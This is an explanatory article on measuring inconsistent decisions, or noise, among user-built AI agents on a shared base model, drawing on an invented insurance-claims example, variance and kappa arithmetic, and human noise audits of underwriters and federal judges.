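# Measuring inconsistent decisions among user-built AI agents that share one base model

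## One decision, many user-built agents

A user-built agent is a large language model, called the base model, plus the instructions, reference files, software connections and settings that one person, the builder, has added to make it do a particular job. Many companies now let ordinary staff build agents on one shared base model. When several of these agents make the same kind of decision, the same case can get a different answer depending on whose agent handles it. Researchers developed the methods for measuring such disagreement before language models existed, by studying people, mostly insurance underwriters, judges and doctors, who also disagree about identical cases.

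In this invented example, an insurer has forty claims handlers. It pays for one base model and gives everyone a tool for building agents on it. Each handler has built an agent that reads a claim file and recommends a settlement. New files go to whichever handler is free. One file comes from a homeowner whose kitchen pipe burst and ruined an eleven-year-old oak floor, and it includes a contractor's quote for $9,000. The policy covers the "reasonable cost" of repair, which leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

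Handler 7's agent is instructed to deduct for wear on anything more than five years old, so it takes a third off the $9,000 quote and recommends $6,000. Handler 12's agent reprices the job line by line, using a regional price list the handler once uploaded, and recommends $7,800. Handler 31 was tired of haggling with contractors and set the agent to accept any licensed contractor's quote below $10,000, so it recommends the full $9,000. Each agent gives sensible reasons, but the homeowner's payout could differ by $3,000 depending on which handler happens to get the claim. A handler still has to approve the figure, but this is a weak check because the handler who approves the $6,000 also wrote the five-year rule.

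### What a builder can change

Two agents that share a model can still disagree because they give it different prompts. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) describes an agent in its simplest form as a component that takes in a prompt and returns a response. The prompt combines standing instructions, some context (such as an earlier conversation) and the task. The model can only produce text. To get a price or a policy document, it outputs a request, the surrounding software carries the request out, and the result may go into another prompt. The insurer's base model therefore receives a different input depending on whether the claim comes with handler 7's text or handler 31's.

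Weber even holds that the prompt constitutes the agent, and that the model processing it is in principle interchangeable. This is a definition rather than a finding, but experiments in which people write their own agents' instructions find that the instructions drive outcomes.

Commercial tools let builders adjust many parts of an agent. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a product in which the builder describes a job in ordinary language or uploads a file, and ChatGPT works out the steps, connects tools, adds skills (reusable instructions for a piece of work) and tests the result. The builder decides which data and tools the agent may use, which actions it may take and where it must stop for approval. Because ChatGPT fills in the steps from a short description, two handlers' agents will differ in some ways that neither handler chose. The agents also keep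 a memory and take corrections in conversation, so two handlers who start with copies of one agent in January could have quite different agents by spring.

Thresholds are easy to overlook. Handler 31's $10,000 limit is a single number in a settings box, but it probably affects more money than a page of instructions would.

The forty agents share the base model and any instructions that the company attaches to all of them. In OpenAI's product, administrators can also restrict which tools and actions each group of users gets, and who may build or share agents. Microsoft promotes features in Copilot Studio, its agent builder, that help administrators enforce an organisation's standards. Access controls can stop an agent from opening the payments system, but they don't determine how much it recommends paying for a floor. A company also can't assume that its agents all use the same model, because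 OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* lists the model and its reasoning effort (roughly, how much computation it spends before answering) among the things a builder can choose. The imaginary insurer has fixed both for all its agents.

### How many such agents there are

The closest real case to the forty-handler insurer is MRH Trowe, an insurance broker. Its teams were trying out AI tools on their own, which risked putting client data into software the firm did not control. The firm responded with one secure system in which about 400 employees can build their own agents, at a running cost of about $14 per employee per month. In September 2026 it was aiming for only 10 to 15 employee-built agents by the end of the year, according to PYMNTS's *MRH Trowe Lets Employees Build Their Own Agent Factory* (2026).

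Other companies have far more. Premera Blue Cross, a health insurer in Washington and Alaska, set out to let employees create their own agents and has over 900 so far, according to Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (2026). One of them cut the time for a task on contract documents from 30 to 45 minutes to about three. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that the bank BBVA regularly used more than 4,000 custom GPTs in 2025, which are versions of ChatGPT with added instructions, knowledge and actions. BBVA's employees created thousands of them (OpenAI, 2025). Executives told the Wall Street Journal in May 2026 that staff at the kidney-care company DaVita have created over 10,000 agents, and that the 3,500 employees of the credit-scoring firm FICO create dozens more every day. Landymore's *Oops* repeats both figures with some scorn.

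The vendors' totals point the same way. OpenAI reported that weekly users of custom GPTs and of Projects, a similar feature, grew about 19-fold during 2025, and that roughly a fifth of all messages from its Enterprise customers went through one or the other. March (2025), in *Microsoft Hits 1MN+ Custom AI Agent Milestone*, reported from the company's earnings call that Microsoft's customers had built over a million custom agents in three months. These are sellers' figures, and the million may well include agents that were never opened again after they were built.

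In April 2026, Gartner (2026), a consultancy that sells advice on managing agents, reported a survey finding that only 13% of organisations think they have the right governance in place for AI agents. It also forecast that the average Global Fortune 500 company will have over 150,000 agents in use by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. An average below 15 across 500 companies makes fewer than 7,500 agents in all, yet BBVA alone regularly used more than half that many custom GPTs in 2025. Gartner must be counting something narrower, so the forecast is best used only for its direction.

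None of these counts separates agents that make decisions from agents that sort email, or shows how many agents do the same job. There are reasons to expect overlap. Michael Friedlander, a chief information officer at Magnum Ice Cream, told the Journal that since everybody can build agents, the company would probably end up with "a lot of people having the same types of agents". He was worried about security and cost. HCAMag's *AI is here. Are your staff using it too much?* comes closer to the insurer's problem. It describes a case in which two agents produce conflicting results and a business decision rests on flawed information. Gartner recommends six steps, from written policies and an inventory of agents to monitoring and staff training. None of them involves giving two agents the same case and comparing their answers.

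### Noise, bias, warranted variation and local fit

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote the book *Noise* with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, defined noise as unwanted variability when he spoke to Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*. He was thinking chiefly of organisations that want their judgments to be consistent. The differences between the insurer's $6,000, $7,800 and $9,000 figures are noise in this sense, because the floor, file and policy were the same and the insurer never meant the outcome to depend on which desk handled the file. Some agents may be stingier than others on all claims (level noise), some may be harsh on floors and generous on roofs (pattern noise), and one agent may give different figures for the same file on different runs (occasion noise).

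Bias is how far a set of judgments is off, on average, in one direction. Suppose the base model's information on carpenters' rates is a few years out of date and all forty agents rely on it. A panel of senior adjusters agrees that the right figure for the floor is $8,500, but the forty recommendations average $7,700. On this claim the agents are biased by $800 against the homeowner, and they would be just as biased if all forty had recommended exactly $7,700.

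Finding the insurer's $800 bias required a reference answer, meaning an agreed correct figure to score against. Kahneman points out that noise is easier to detect, because the spread of the answers is visible even when nobody knows the right one. "Bias" here means only that the average answer is off. Kahneman also uses the word for the psychological mechanism that pushes a person towards a mistake, and in everyday speech it often means prejudice.

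Warranted variation is a difference in decisions that follows from a fact the organisation accepts as relevant. Two homeowners with the same ruined floor should get different amounts if one policy deducts for wear and the other replaces old with new, or if labour costs a third more in one city than in the other. A rough test is to have two handlers swap files. The difference came from the claim if the same file still gets the higher payment, and from the agent if the same handler's agent still gives the higher payment.

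Handler 31 may have a good reason for paying quotes in full, for instance that disputes cost the company more than they save. But the extra money is still noise until the insurer agrees that it wants to settle claims this way. The handler may know something that head office doesn't, but a sound reason would apply to every claimant with a reasonable quote, so the handler should take it to the company instead of leaving it in one agent's settings.

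Local fit is the gain in accuracy or suitability from adapting an agent to the conditions of one team, place or clientele. Handler 22 deals mostly with a coastal town and has given the agent a file of what builders there charged after the last three storms. If this agent's estimates for the town are closer to the final invoices than those of the other thirty-nine agents, that improvement is local fit. Someone still has to measure the gain, because a handler's effort on the file doesn't guarantee it. The gain is also limited to the town, since the same storm prices would add noise to estimates for inland claims.

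Microsoft argues that the organisations getting the most distinct value from AI start with how specific roles work and build around that. It reports that in its own human resources operation, an agent tuned to the staff's quality standards achieved a fivefold improvement in successful tasks over a general-purpose model, counting only consistently perfect results as successes. Microsoft sells this kind of tuning, and the agent serves a whole department, so the result supports adapting an agent to the work but not having forty people each adapt their own.

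### Why a builder cannot see noise

Handler 7 will not discover any of this by looking only at their own agent. It applies the five-year rule, gives its reasons and recommends amounts that look right to the person who wrote the rule. The $6,000 may be too low, but nobody can identify noise in that one amount, because noise is a statistical property of many judgments. Kahneman made this point about noise in people's judgments, and it applies just as well to agents.

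Testing by individual builders only partly addresses inconsistency. A careful builder tries the agent on some old claims before using it and corrects whatever looks wrong. But the builder judges the results by their own sense of a fair settlement, so the agent passes when it reproduces the builder's habits. Forty conscientious handlers could each test thoroughly and still build agents that apply forty different habits, faster than the handlers did. Builders can catch occasion noise, the variation in one agent's decisions on the same file, by running that file ten times.

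Nobody else at the insurer has a much better view. The homeowner sees one payment. The handlers' manager sees forty averages, but they cover different files, so a low average might reflect an agent that sets low payments or a month of small claims. Administrators of OpenAI's product can inspect every agent's configuration and runs, but reading forty sets of instructions is a poor way to predict forty payments because, as Weber notes, small changes in wording can substantially change a prompt's effect. Somebody has to give the same file to many agents and compare the answers. Kahneman and his co-authors call the human version of this a noise audit, in which employees who do interchangeable jobs all judge the same realistic case and each put a precise number on it.

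### Agents that ought to differ, and single agents

Variability is not always unwanted. If the insurer puts the floor repair out to tender and three contractors each send an agent to bid, the bids should differ because the contractors have different costs, workloads and terms. Three identical bids would look suspicious. If a manager asks ten agents for new ways to detect fraud, ten copies of one idea are no more useful than one. Kahneman's own examples are film reviewers, creative work, and teams whose members bring different expertise and make partial judgments. Similarly, an agent that checks a claim for fraud and an agent that prices carpentry answer different questions. Variability among the forty settlement agents is unwanted because they all answer the same question, any of them could have received the file, and the answer goes out in the company's name.

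At the other extreme, a company can run one system for everybody. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes such a system, Nemo, which the company deployed in Australia to automate the back-office processing of thousands of simple claims. With a single system, a claimant's outcome doesn't depend on whose agent handles the claim, though repeated runs may still differ. Any bias in the system affects every claimant, and there is no second agent whose answers might reveal it.

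A shared chatbot is not quite the same arrangement, because people type their own requests. AXA rolled out its internal service, Secure GPT, to roughly 140,000 employees, according to an earlier company figure cited in *AXA rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to employees worldwide* (Recamara, 2026). If forty handlers asked that service about the same claim, they would still be writing forty sets of instructions, but without saving them as agents.

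## The arithmetic of noise among agents

Suppose the insurer picks three of its forty agents and gives each of them the same three claims. It runs every agent on every claim many times and records the average payment, so that the luck of any single run drops out. The results, in thousands of dollars, are:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Claim average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 12 |
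| Claim 2 | 22 | 18 | 26 | 22 |
| Claim 3 | 28 | 36 | 32 | 32 |
| Agent average | 20 | 22 | 24 | 22 |

Every agent judged every claim, which makes this a crossed design. Agent A's average therefore can't be low because it got smaller claims than the other two agents.

### The parts of a decision

The usual model for such a table treats each decision as a sum:

decision = grand mean + case effect + agent effect + agent-by-case effect + run effect

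The grand mean, the average of the whole table, is 22. A case effect is a claim's average minus the grand mean, so the three claims have effects of −10, 0 and +10. These differences are desirable, since a bigger loss should bring a bigger payment. An agent effect is an agent's average minus the grand mean, so the effects are −2 for A, 0 for B and +2 for C.

Those numbers already predict a payment for every cell. Agent A should pay 22 + 0 − 2 = 20 on claim 2. It actually pays 22, and the extra 2 is the agent-by-case effect, which is what remains after allowing for the size of the claim and for A's general stinginess. The full set looks like this:

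| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claim 2 | +2 | −4 | +2 |
| Claim 3 | −2 | +4 | −2 |

The run effect is the gap between an agent's answer on one run and its usual answer on the same claim. Both tables average over many runs, which removes this effect.

Level noise is the spread of the agent effects, pattern noise is the spread of the agent-by-case effects, and occasion noise is the spread of the run effects. The measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, because the variances of unrelated effects add up. The level variance is (4 + 0 + 4) / 3 = 2.67. The squares of the nine cells in the second table sum to 48, so the pattern variance is 48 / 9 = 5.33. If repeated runs of one agent on one claim have a variance of 1, the total noise variance is 2.67 + 5.33 + 1 = 9. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 3,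 so a typical payment lies about $3,000 from the agents' average for that claim.

Books and papers divide this total slightly differently. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, which applies the ideas of Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein to radiation oncology, counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise, which would make the pattern variance here 6.33. Keeping the two apart makes sense for agents because repeat runs are easy. An agent with its memory switched off starts each run afresh, whereas a doctor who sees the same scan twice may remember it.

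Level and pattern noise can arise without any randomness. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* cites the point that two judges who each apply a fixed rule will still produce noise if their rules differ. Handler 7's five-year deduction and handler 31's $10,000 limit are such rules. Making every agent perfectly repeatable would reduce the total from 9 to 8.

Agent B shows why comparing averages is not enough. Its average payment of $22,000 equals the group's, so a manager who compared only averages would question A and C but not B. Yet B accounts for 32 of the 48 squared units of pattern noise, because it pays $4,000 less than the group average on claim 2 and $4,000 more on claim 3. These differences cancel out in the insurer's accounts, but the second claimant still receives $4,000 less than the group average.

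### From noise to error

Noise also makes decisions less accurate. Kahneman told Nesterak that the equation linking noise to error is "completely trivial" but extremely important, and it takes only a few lines to derive. Let *t* be the right payment for a claim, *x* one agent's payment and *m* the average of all the agents' payments. Each agent's error splits in two:

*x* − *t* = (*m* − *t*) + (*x* − *m*)

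Squaring both sides gives:

(*x* − *t*)² = (*m* − *t*)² + 2(*m* − *t*)(*x* − *m*) + (*x* − *m*)²

Now average over the agents. The term (*m* − *t*)² is the same for all of them, and it is the bias squared. The middle term disappears, because distances from an average always cancel out. The average of (*x* − *m*)² is the noise variance, or noise squared if "noise" means the standard deviation. So:

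mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Claim 2 provides a check. If the right payment is 20, the three agents' payments of 22, 18 and 26 have errors of +2, −2 and +6, and the average squared error is 14.67. This equals the squared bias, 2² = 4, plus the variance of the payments, 10.67.

For the whole table, suppose the right payments are 10, 20 and 30, which average 20. The agents' average is 22, so the bias is 2 and the mean squared error is 4 + 9 = 13. This sum works only because the agents' average overpayment is the same $2,000 on every claim. If the right payments were 12, 18 and 30, they would still average 20, but the average overpayments would be 0, 4 and 2. Their squares average 6.67 instead of 4, which raises the mean squared error to 15.67. The additional 2.67 is error that the agents share on particular claims, and neither the overall bias nor the noise includes it.

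Some of that shared error may come from the claim file. If the file doesn't mention rot under the oak floor, every agent will miss it. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* describes an older method, lens-model analysis, that separates errors due to inconsistent use of the evidence from errors due to evidence that is only loosely related to the truth.

In the example with a mean squared error of 13, removing the bias would leave 9, and removing the noise would leave 4 if the agents all converged on their current average. If the insurer instead made everybody use a copy of agent C, the agents would no longer disagree, but the mean squared error would rise to 19.67. With copies of A it would fall to 3.67, and with copies of B it would rise to 15.67. These three figures average 13, so an insurer that picks its standard agent at random should expect consistency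 but no gain in accuracy.

The equation also squares each error, so a $4,000 mistake counts as four times as bad as a $2,000 one, and overpaying counts the same as underpaying. An insurer that faces a lawsuit for every serious underpayment would want to count serious underpayments separately.

### The noise index

A standard deviation of $3,000 would be large for broken-window claims but small for factory-fire claims, so the noise index uses percentages. For each pair of agents, the difference between their payments is divided by the pair's average, and the index is the mean of these results over all pairs. Collins's blog post *Noise*, which predates the book of the same name, gives the example of prices of $200 and $400, which differ by $200 and average $300, giving an index of about 67%. He interprets the index as the relative difference to expect between two decision-makers picked at random.

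On claim 2, agents A and B differ by 4, which is 20% of their average payment of 20. A and C differ by 4 on an average of 24 (17%), and B and C by 8 on an average of 22 (36%). The index is the mean of these percentages, about 24%. Claim 3 has the same variance as claim 2 but an index of only 17%, because its payments are larger. Claim 1 has a quarter of the variance and an index of 22%. The dollar figure suits an insurer worried about its total payouts, while the percentage suits one worried about how differently it treats people with similar losses.

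The index exaggerates differences between small quantities. *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis* (Ewen, Canessa and colleagues, 2026) applied it to seven experts' estimates of the disease risks of releasing the sihek, a kingfisher extinct in the wild, on a Pacific atoll. The experts' best guesses differed by between 94% and 151%, depending on the disease. Some of that difference comes from the index itself. If one expert expects one extra bird to die and another expects three, they are 100% apart over two birds. If one expects no extra deaths and the other expects any, the pair scores the maximum of 200%. But small numbers can't explain all of the difference, because the index was also about 120% for the chance of infection with West Nile virus, which the panel thought was high.

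### Yes-or-no decisions

Some agents decide only whether to refer a claim to the fraud team, so there is no payment to average. The simplest measure is the pairwise disagreement rate, the share of pairs of agents that give different answers on the same case. If 10 of the forty agents refer a claim and 30 don't, 300 of the 780 pairs disagree, or 38%. The average rate over many claims is the chance that a second agent, picked at random, would have decided a claim differently.

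The trouble is that two agents can agree a great deal by accident. Agents that each refer 5% of claims, chosen by lottery, would still agree on about 90% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, defines it as:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each agent kept its own rate of yes answers but answered at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

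Kappa can mislead when one answer is rare. If two agents each refer five of 100 claims, with two referrals in common, they differ on six claims, so observed agreement is 94%. Chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.5%, and kappa is 3.5 / 9.5 = 0.37. If each agent instead refers 50 claims and they again differ on six, chance agreement is only 50% and kappa is 0.88. The same number of people got inconsistent treatment in both batches. If each agent refers only one claim, and not the same one, they agree on 98 claims, but kappa is slightly below zero.

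The low kappa is still informative. Of the eight claims in the first batch that at least one agent referred, both agents referred only two, which is poor if the aim is to find fraud. But a company that set one minimum kappa for all its decisions would tolerate the least disagreement where one answer is rare. Such lopsided decisions are common. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, examined a safety test in which 94% of answers were rated safe, with the disagreement concentrated in the other 6%. Reporting the disagreement rate, kappa and the raw counts together is safest.

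For more than two agents, Fleiss's kappa averages agreement over all pairs, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing answers. Weighted kappa suits ordered ratings, where a disagreement between 1 and 5 should count more than one between 1 and 2.

### Estimating the parts and predicting the effect of changes

The results so far describe three agents and three claims, but the insurer wants to know about its other claims and about agents its staff have yet to build. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for measurements of human behaviour, addresses this problem. A generalizability study (G-study) estimates the variance components from a sample, and a decision study (D-study) uses them to predict how reliable a different arrangement would be.

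Messing's version for language models fits user-built agents well because its calculation treats everything a handler configures on the shared model (the standing instructions, tools and control loop) as one "prompt variant".

Dividing by the number of cells, as above, correctly describes these nine payments, but it understates the variance among agents in general, because the distances are measured from the small sample's own average, which always lies in the middle of that sample. Dividing by a smaller number corrects for this. For pattern noise, dividing the sum of 48 by (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4 gives 12 instead of 5.33. For the agents' averages, adding the squared distances of 4, 0 and 4 and dividing by 2 gives 4.

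That 4 still isn't the level variance, because pattern noise also affects the averages. An agent that is harsh on two of the three test claims will look like a harsh agent. Pattern noise with a variance of 12, averaged over three claims, would give the agents' averages a variance of 12 / 3 = 4 even if no agent were generally harsh or generous. Subtracting this leaves a level variance of 0, so A might well look generous on three different claims. From the same table, the simple division gives 2.67 for level and 5.33 for pattern, while the unbiased method gives 0 and 12.

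Simple division is right if the insurer cares only about these agents and these claims. If it tests all forty of its agents on a sample of claims, it still has to subtract the leak, because it hasn't tested every claim. With so few cells, the subtraction can give a negative estimate, although a variance can't be negative. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, follows the standard practice of setting such estimates to zero.

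A G-study also needs repeated runs. With only one run per agent and claim, researchers can't distinguish an agent's lasting quirks from passing ones, and the pattern estimate in the example would include the run variance and be about 13. The error can be much larger. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) reported that run-to-run variance made up 10% to 34% of the total, depending on what was measured, and warned that studies that ignore it will attribute it to the prompts and models.

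With the unbiased estimates, one run of one agent has a noise variance of 13, of which 12 comes from differences between agents and 1 from differences between runs. Averaging ten runs of that agent reduces the run part to 0.1, for a total of 12.1. Averaging one run from each of three agents divides the whole variance by three, to 4.3, although this figure leaves out the errors that agents on one base model share. Testing on more claims doesn't make any single payment more accurate, but it makes the estimate of each agent's average more precise. The pattern noise remaining in that average has a variance of 4 with three claims and 0.25 with 48.

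Extra testing eventually adds little precision. In Messing's safety example, moving from one prompt and one judging model to three of each cut the projected standard error of the average score by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats cost 120 times as much as the original setup and cut the error by only another 5%.

D-studies usually report a reliability coefficient, the share of the variance that comes from real differences between cases. The same method puts the variance between claims at 96, so the reliability of one run of one agent is 96 / (96 + 13) = 0.88. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) sets out two versions of the coefficient for a crossed study of models and prompts. The relative version ignores level noise and is enough if agents only rank claims for urgency. The absolute version includes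 level noise and is the right one for payments, because an agent with a lower average than the others pays claimants less even if it ranks their claims perfectly.

The agents have a reliability of 0.88 even though their payments on the same claim have a standard deviation of $3,600. The coefficient is high because the test claims range from about $12,000 to $32,000. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, found a similar effect among four Norwegian research funders. Reviewers for the Foundation Dam differed least from the mean score, by an average of 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, and reviewers for the Kavli Trust differed most, by 1.00 points. Yet a single review was less reliable at Dam (0.18) than at Kavli (0.26), because Dam's scores were much closer together. An insurer could raise its reliability coefficient just by adding a few very large claims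 to the test, so it should also ask for the noise in dollars.

### Errors that all the agents share

Adding 5 to every payment in the first table means that each agent pays another $5,000 too much on every claim, but it does not change the agent effects, the agent-by-case effects or any of the noise variances. The noise index for claim 2 even improves, from 24% to 20%, because the same gaps are now smaller relative to the payments.

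When forty agents inherit an error from their base model, an error that affects every claim equally becomes part of the grand mean. If the model goes wrong only on oak floors, the error ends up in the case effects, where it looks like a legitimate difference between claims. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves more generally that when agents' answers depend on a case only through a representation they all share, no statistic computed from those answers can distinguish a correct consensus from a wrong one.

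Even models from different companies make some of the same mistakes. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families gave unanimous wrong answers to six of 198 hard science questions, or four excluding two doubtful cases. On one physics problem, all four answered 2,500 revolutions instead of the reference answer of 3,536 because they set up the acceleration phase in the same way. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that models used as judges had errors about as correlated across providers as within one provider. Changing the style of the prompt made little difference to the overall dependence, which suggests that forty sets of instructions would not produce forty independent opinions.

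Still, errors can coincide without a common flaw in the model, because some cases are harder than others. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested copies of the same model on judging a teammate in the card game Hanabi, and found that differences in difficulty alone would make all the copies fail together 3.8 to 11.2 times as often as independent errors would. Two smaller models showed no more joint errors than difficulty predicted, but Claude Opus 5.5 had 1.66 times the predicted rate. The reference answer may also be wrong. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), three judging models all contradicted a human voter on 15.8% of comparisons, against 3.5% expected by chance, but each comparison had only one vote, so voters with unusual preferences could produce the same result.

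Finding a shared error therefore requires a reference answer, although reordering the input can reveal some errors without one. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that a judge that favours whichever answer comes first will change its verdict when the order is reversed. The insurer could likewise move the contractor's quote from the top of the file to the bottom and see whether the payments change, but this only works for errors that somebody has already thought of.

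### When pattern noise might be local fit

Agent B contributes two-thirds of the pattern variance, but it could still be the most accurate agent. Suppose claim 3 comes from a coastal town whose storm prices B's builder has collected, and the correct payments are 12, 18 and 36. Agent B is then right on all three claims, and A and C are wrong on all three. The pattern variance is still 5.33, because the agents' payments in the table haven't changed.

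The agent-by-case effect measures how far an agent's judgment of a case is from what the other agents would lead one to expect, so its size doesn't indicate whether the agent has an odd habit or knows something useful. The same problem arises with human experts. Hesselberg and colleagues expected reviewers chosen for their specialist knowledge to agree more than ordinary panel members, but found about 15% more disagreement. The specialists may have noticed different things or had stronger personal tastes, and there is no way to tell which from the scores.

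Messing's method avoids the problem by requiring all the prompt variants to keep the same task and scoring rubric, which user-built agents often don't do. Handler 7's five-year rule, unlike a rewording, changes what the agent is estimating. The variance is still worth calculating, but calling all of it noise requires judging which rules the insurer accepts. A table of payments is also not enough to tell local fit from noise, because it doesn't show which claims come from the conditions the builder had in mind or what the right payments on those claims were.

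## Same-case tests of underwriters and judges

A table like the one for agents A, B and C requires several decision-makers to judge the same cases, which rarely happens at work because each file goes to one person. Researchers have run such tests with insurance staff, with fifty federal judges in and around New York, and with a national sample of federal judges. Colleagues disagreed widely in all three studies, but some of the studies show the reasons better than others.

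### The insurance and finance audits

A *Harvard Business Review* article also called *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) describes a customer who mistakenly sent the same application to two offices of a financial services firm. The offices returned very different quotes, and the customer took the business to a competitor. In a noise audit, an organization deliberately has different people judge the same case and compares their answers.

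The article describes audits at two financial organisations. Managers wrote several realistic case files, and employees spent about half a day putting a dollar amount on two to four of them, as they would in their normal work. Everyone did this on the same day so that news of the exercise couldn't spread. The organisers didn't mention their interest in consistency. At one organisation, they said they wanted to understand how the staff thought, make their tools more useful and improve communication.

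About 70 people took part at organisation A and about 50 at organisation B. The noise index is the average percentage gap between two people's figures for the same case. It averaged 48% over A's six cases and 60% over B's four, whereas executives had expected 5% to 10%. The lowest index for any case was 34%. People with five or more years in the job disagreed about as much as the whole group, by 46% at A and 62% at B.

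The figures people usually quote come from the later book by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), which describes a test at one insurance company of underwriters, who set premiums, and claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost. Executives wrote five representative cases for each group, and each employee judged two or three of them alone. The median difference between two employees, as a percentage of their average, was 55% for underwriters and 43% for adjusters. If one underwriter quoted $9,500, a difference of 55% would put the other at $16,700. Most of the company's executives had guessed 10% or less. Among 828 executives from various industries, 10% was both the median and the most common guess for the difference between experts.

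The article and the book may be describing the same audits. In a talk quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman recalled 50 people pricing insurance for financial firms against fraud, which fits both organisation B and the book's underwriters. Each account has ten cases. The article's averages of 60% and 48% are a little above the book's medians of 55% and 43%, as you would expect if a few pairs were very far apart. But the article describes two organisations, with six and four cases, while the book describes one company with two sets of five, so the match is only a guess.

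Neither the article nor the book's chapter on the audit names the company or prints the case files and individual quotes. Outsiders therefore can't recalculate the 55%, judge whether the cases were unusually hard, or divide the disagreement into level, pattern and occasion noise. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021) gives the underwriters' differences over a specific policy as an example of pattern noise, but those differences also include level noise and occasion noise. Occasion noise could be a large part of the total. In an example from the *Harvard Business Review* article, software developers estimated the time for the same task on two different days, and each developer's two estimates differed by 71% on average.

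The cost of the noise is also uncertain, because the figures are executives' informed guesses rather than recorded losses. Executives at one of the organisations in the article estimated what it would lose if somebody assessed a $100,000 case at $115,000 or $85,000. Over a year's assessments, the total ran to billions. In the book, a senior executive puts the annual cost of noise in underwriting at hundreds of millions of dollars.

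One objection to the comparison with courts, raised in *Book review Noise by Daniel Kahneman Olivier Sibony and Cass R Sunstein* (2021), is that insurers compete with each other, customers shop around, and nobody knows the correct premium for an unusual risk, even after the policy has ended. Without a known correct premium, the audit can't show which underwriter was right, but that doesn't make disagreement within one company harmless. *Noise* itself accepts that competing firms should reach different views, and objects only when a firm picks one of its own staff more or less at random to speak for it. Shopping around probably makes this noise more expensive, because customers will accept the quotes that are too low and reject the ones that are too high.

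The book also reports that executives at an asset management company heard about the insurance results and ran their own audit. They gave 42 experienced investors at the firm a one-page description of a business, with simplified accounts for three years and projections for two more, and asked for the fair value of its shares. The median difference between estimates was 41%, although the investors all used the same valuation methods. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem Noise* suggests that insurers run this kind of test on their own underwriters and adjusters. Results from a second insurer would be valuable, but an insurer that found a 55% gap would have little reason to publish it.

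### Fifty judges and thirty reports

The federal judges of the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, published much more about themselves. In 1974 a committee of judges, lawyers and probation officers wanted to know how much a defendant's sentence depended on the judge. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) reports an experiment with all 43 of the circuit's active judges and seven senior ones.

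The judges received thirty presentence reports, five a week for six weeks. A presentence report is a probation officer's account of the crime and the offender, which a judge reads before passing sentence. The first twenty were real reports from the circuit's files with identifying details changed. The researchers chose them to represent the courts' ordinary cases. Judges did not receive a case if they had sentenced the actual defendant. The judges returned 1,442 of the 1,465 reports sent out, about as many sentences as they would normally pass in half a year.

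These are the results for five of the twenty representative cases, leaving out any probation that followed a prison term:

| Case | Harshest sentence | Median sentence | Most lenient sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Extortionate lending and tax offences | 20 years in prison, $65,000 fine | 10 years, $50,000 fine | 3 years |
| 2. Bank robbery | 18 years, $5,000 fine | 10 years | 5 years |
| 3. Selling heroin | 10 years | 5 years | 1 year |
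| 4. Theft from an interstate shipment | 7½ years | 3 years | 4 years' probation |
| 17. Transporting stolen securities | 3 years | 3 years' probation | 1 year's probation |

These ranges reflect disagreement among many judges, not just a few eccentric ones. In Case 1, twelve judges gave 15 years or more and another twelve gave 8 years or less. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether to imprison the offender, and in the other four they all chose prison. Even without the five harshest and five most lenient sentences in each case, the disagreement about prison remains in 12 cases. Parole would have narrowed some of the gaps, but in Case 1 the earliest possible release would still have ranged from one year to six years and eight months.

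Geography and experience explained little of the disagreement. Judges in the Eastern District of New York were probably a bit harsher than the rest, but judges within a district differed far more than the districts did. The 32 judges who had joined the bench by 1968 disagreed among themselves about as much as the 18 who had joined since 1971.

Partridge and Eldridge also tested whether the disparity arose because some judges were generally harsher than others. They ranked the sentences in each case from 1 (harshest) to 50 (most lenient) and compared each judge's ranks across the thirteen cases with the most complete answers. A judge who was always in the middle would average 25.5, and 29 of the 50 judges had averages within three points of that. But 26 of those 29 were among the ten harshest judges in at least one case and among the ten most lenient in another. Judge 33, with an average of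 27.0, gave the most lenient sentence in one case and the second harshest in another. Only two judges were consistently severe and only one was consistently lenient, and removing them would not have reduced the disparity by much.

In the terms of the previous section, most of the disagreement was pattern noise, and level noise was small. Partridge and Eldridge didn't calculate the shares, but their table of average ranks allows a rough estimate. The fifty averages have a variance of about 37. Part of this is pattern noise, because thirteen cases are too few to average it away, and subtracting it leaves a level variance of about 23. The rest of the variance in ranks is roughly 190, so level noise accounts for about a tenth of the total.

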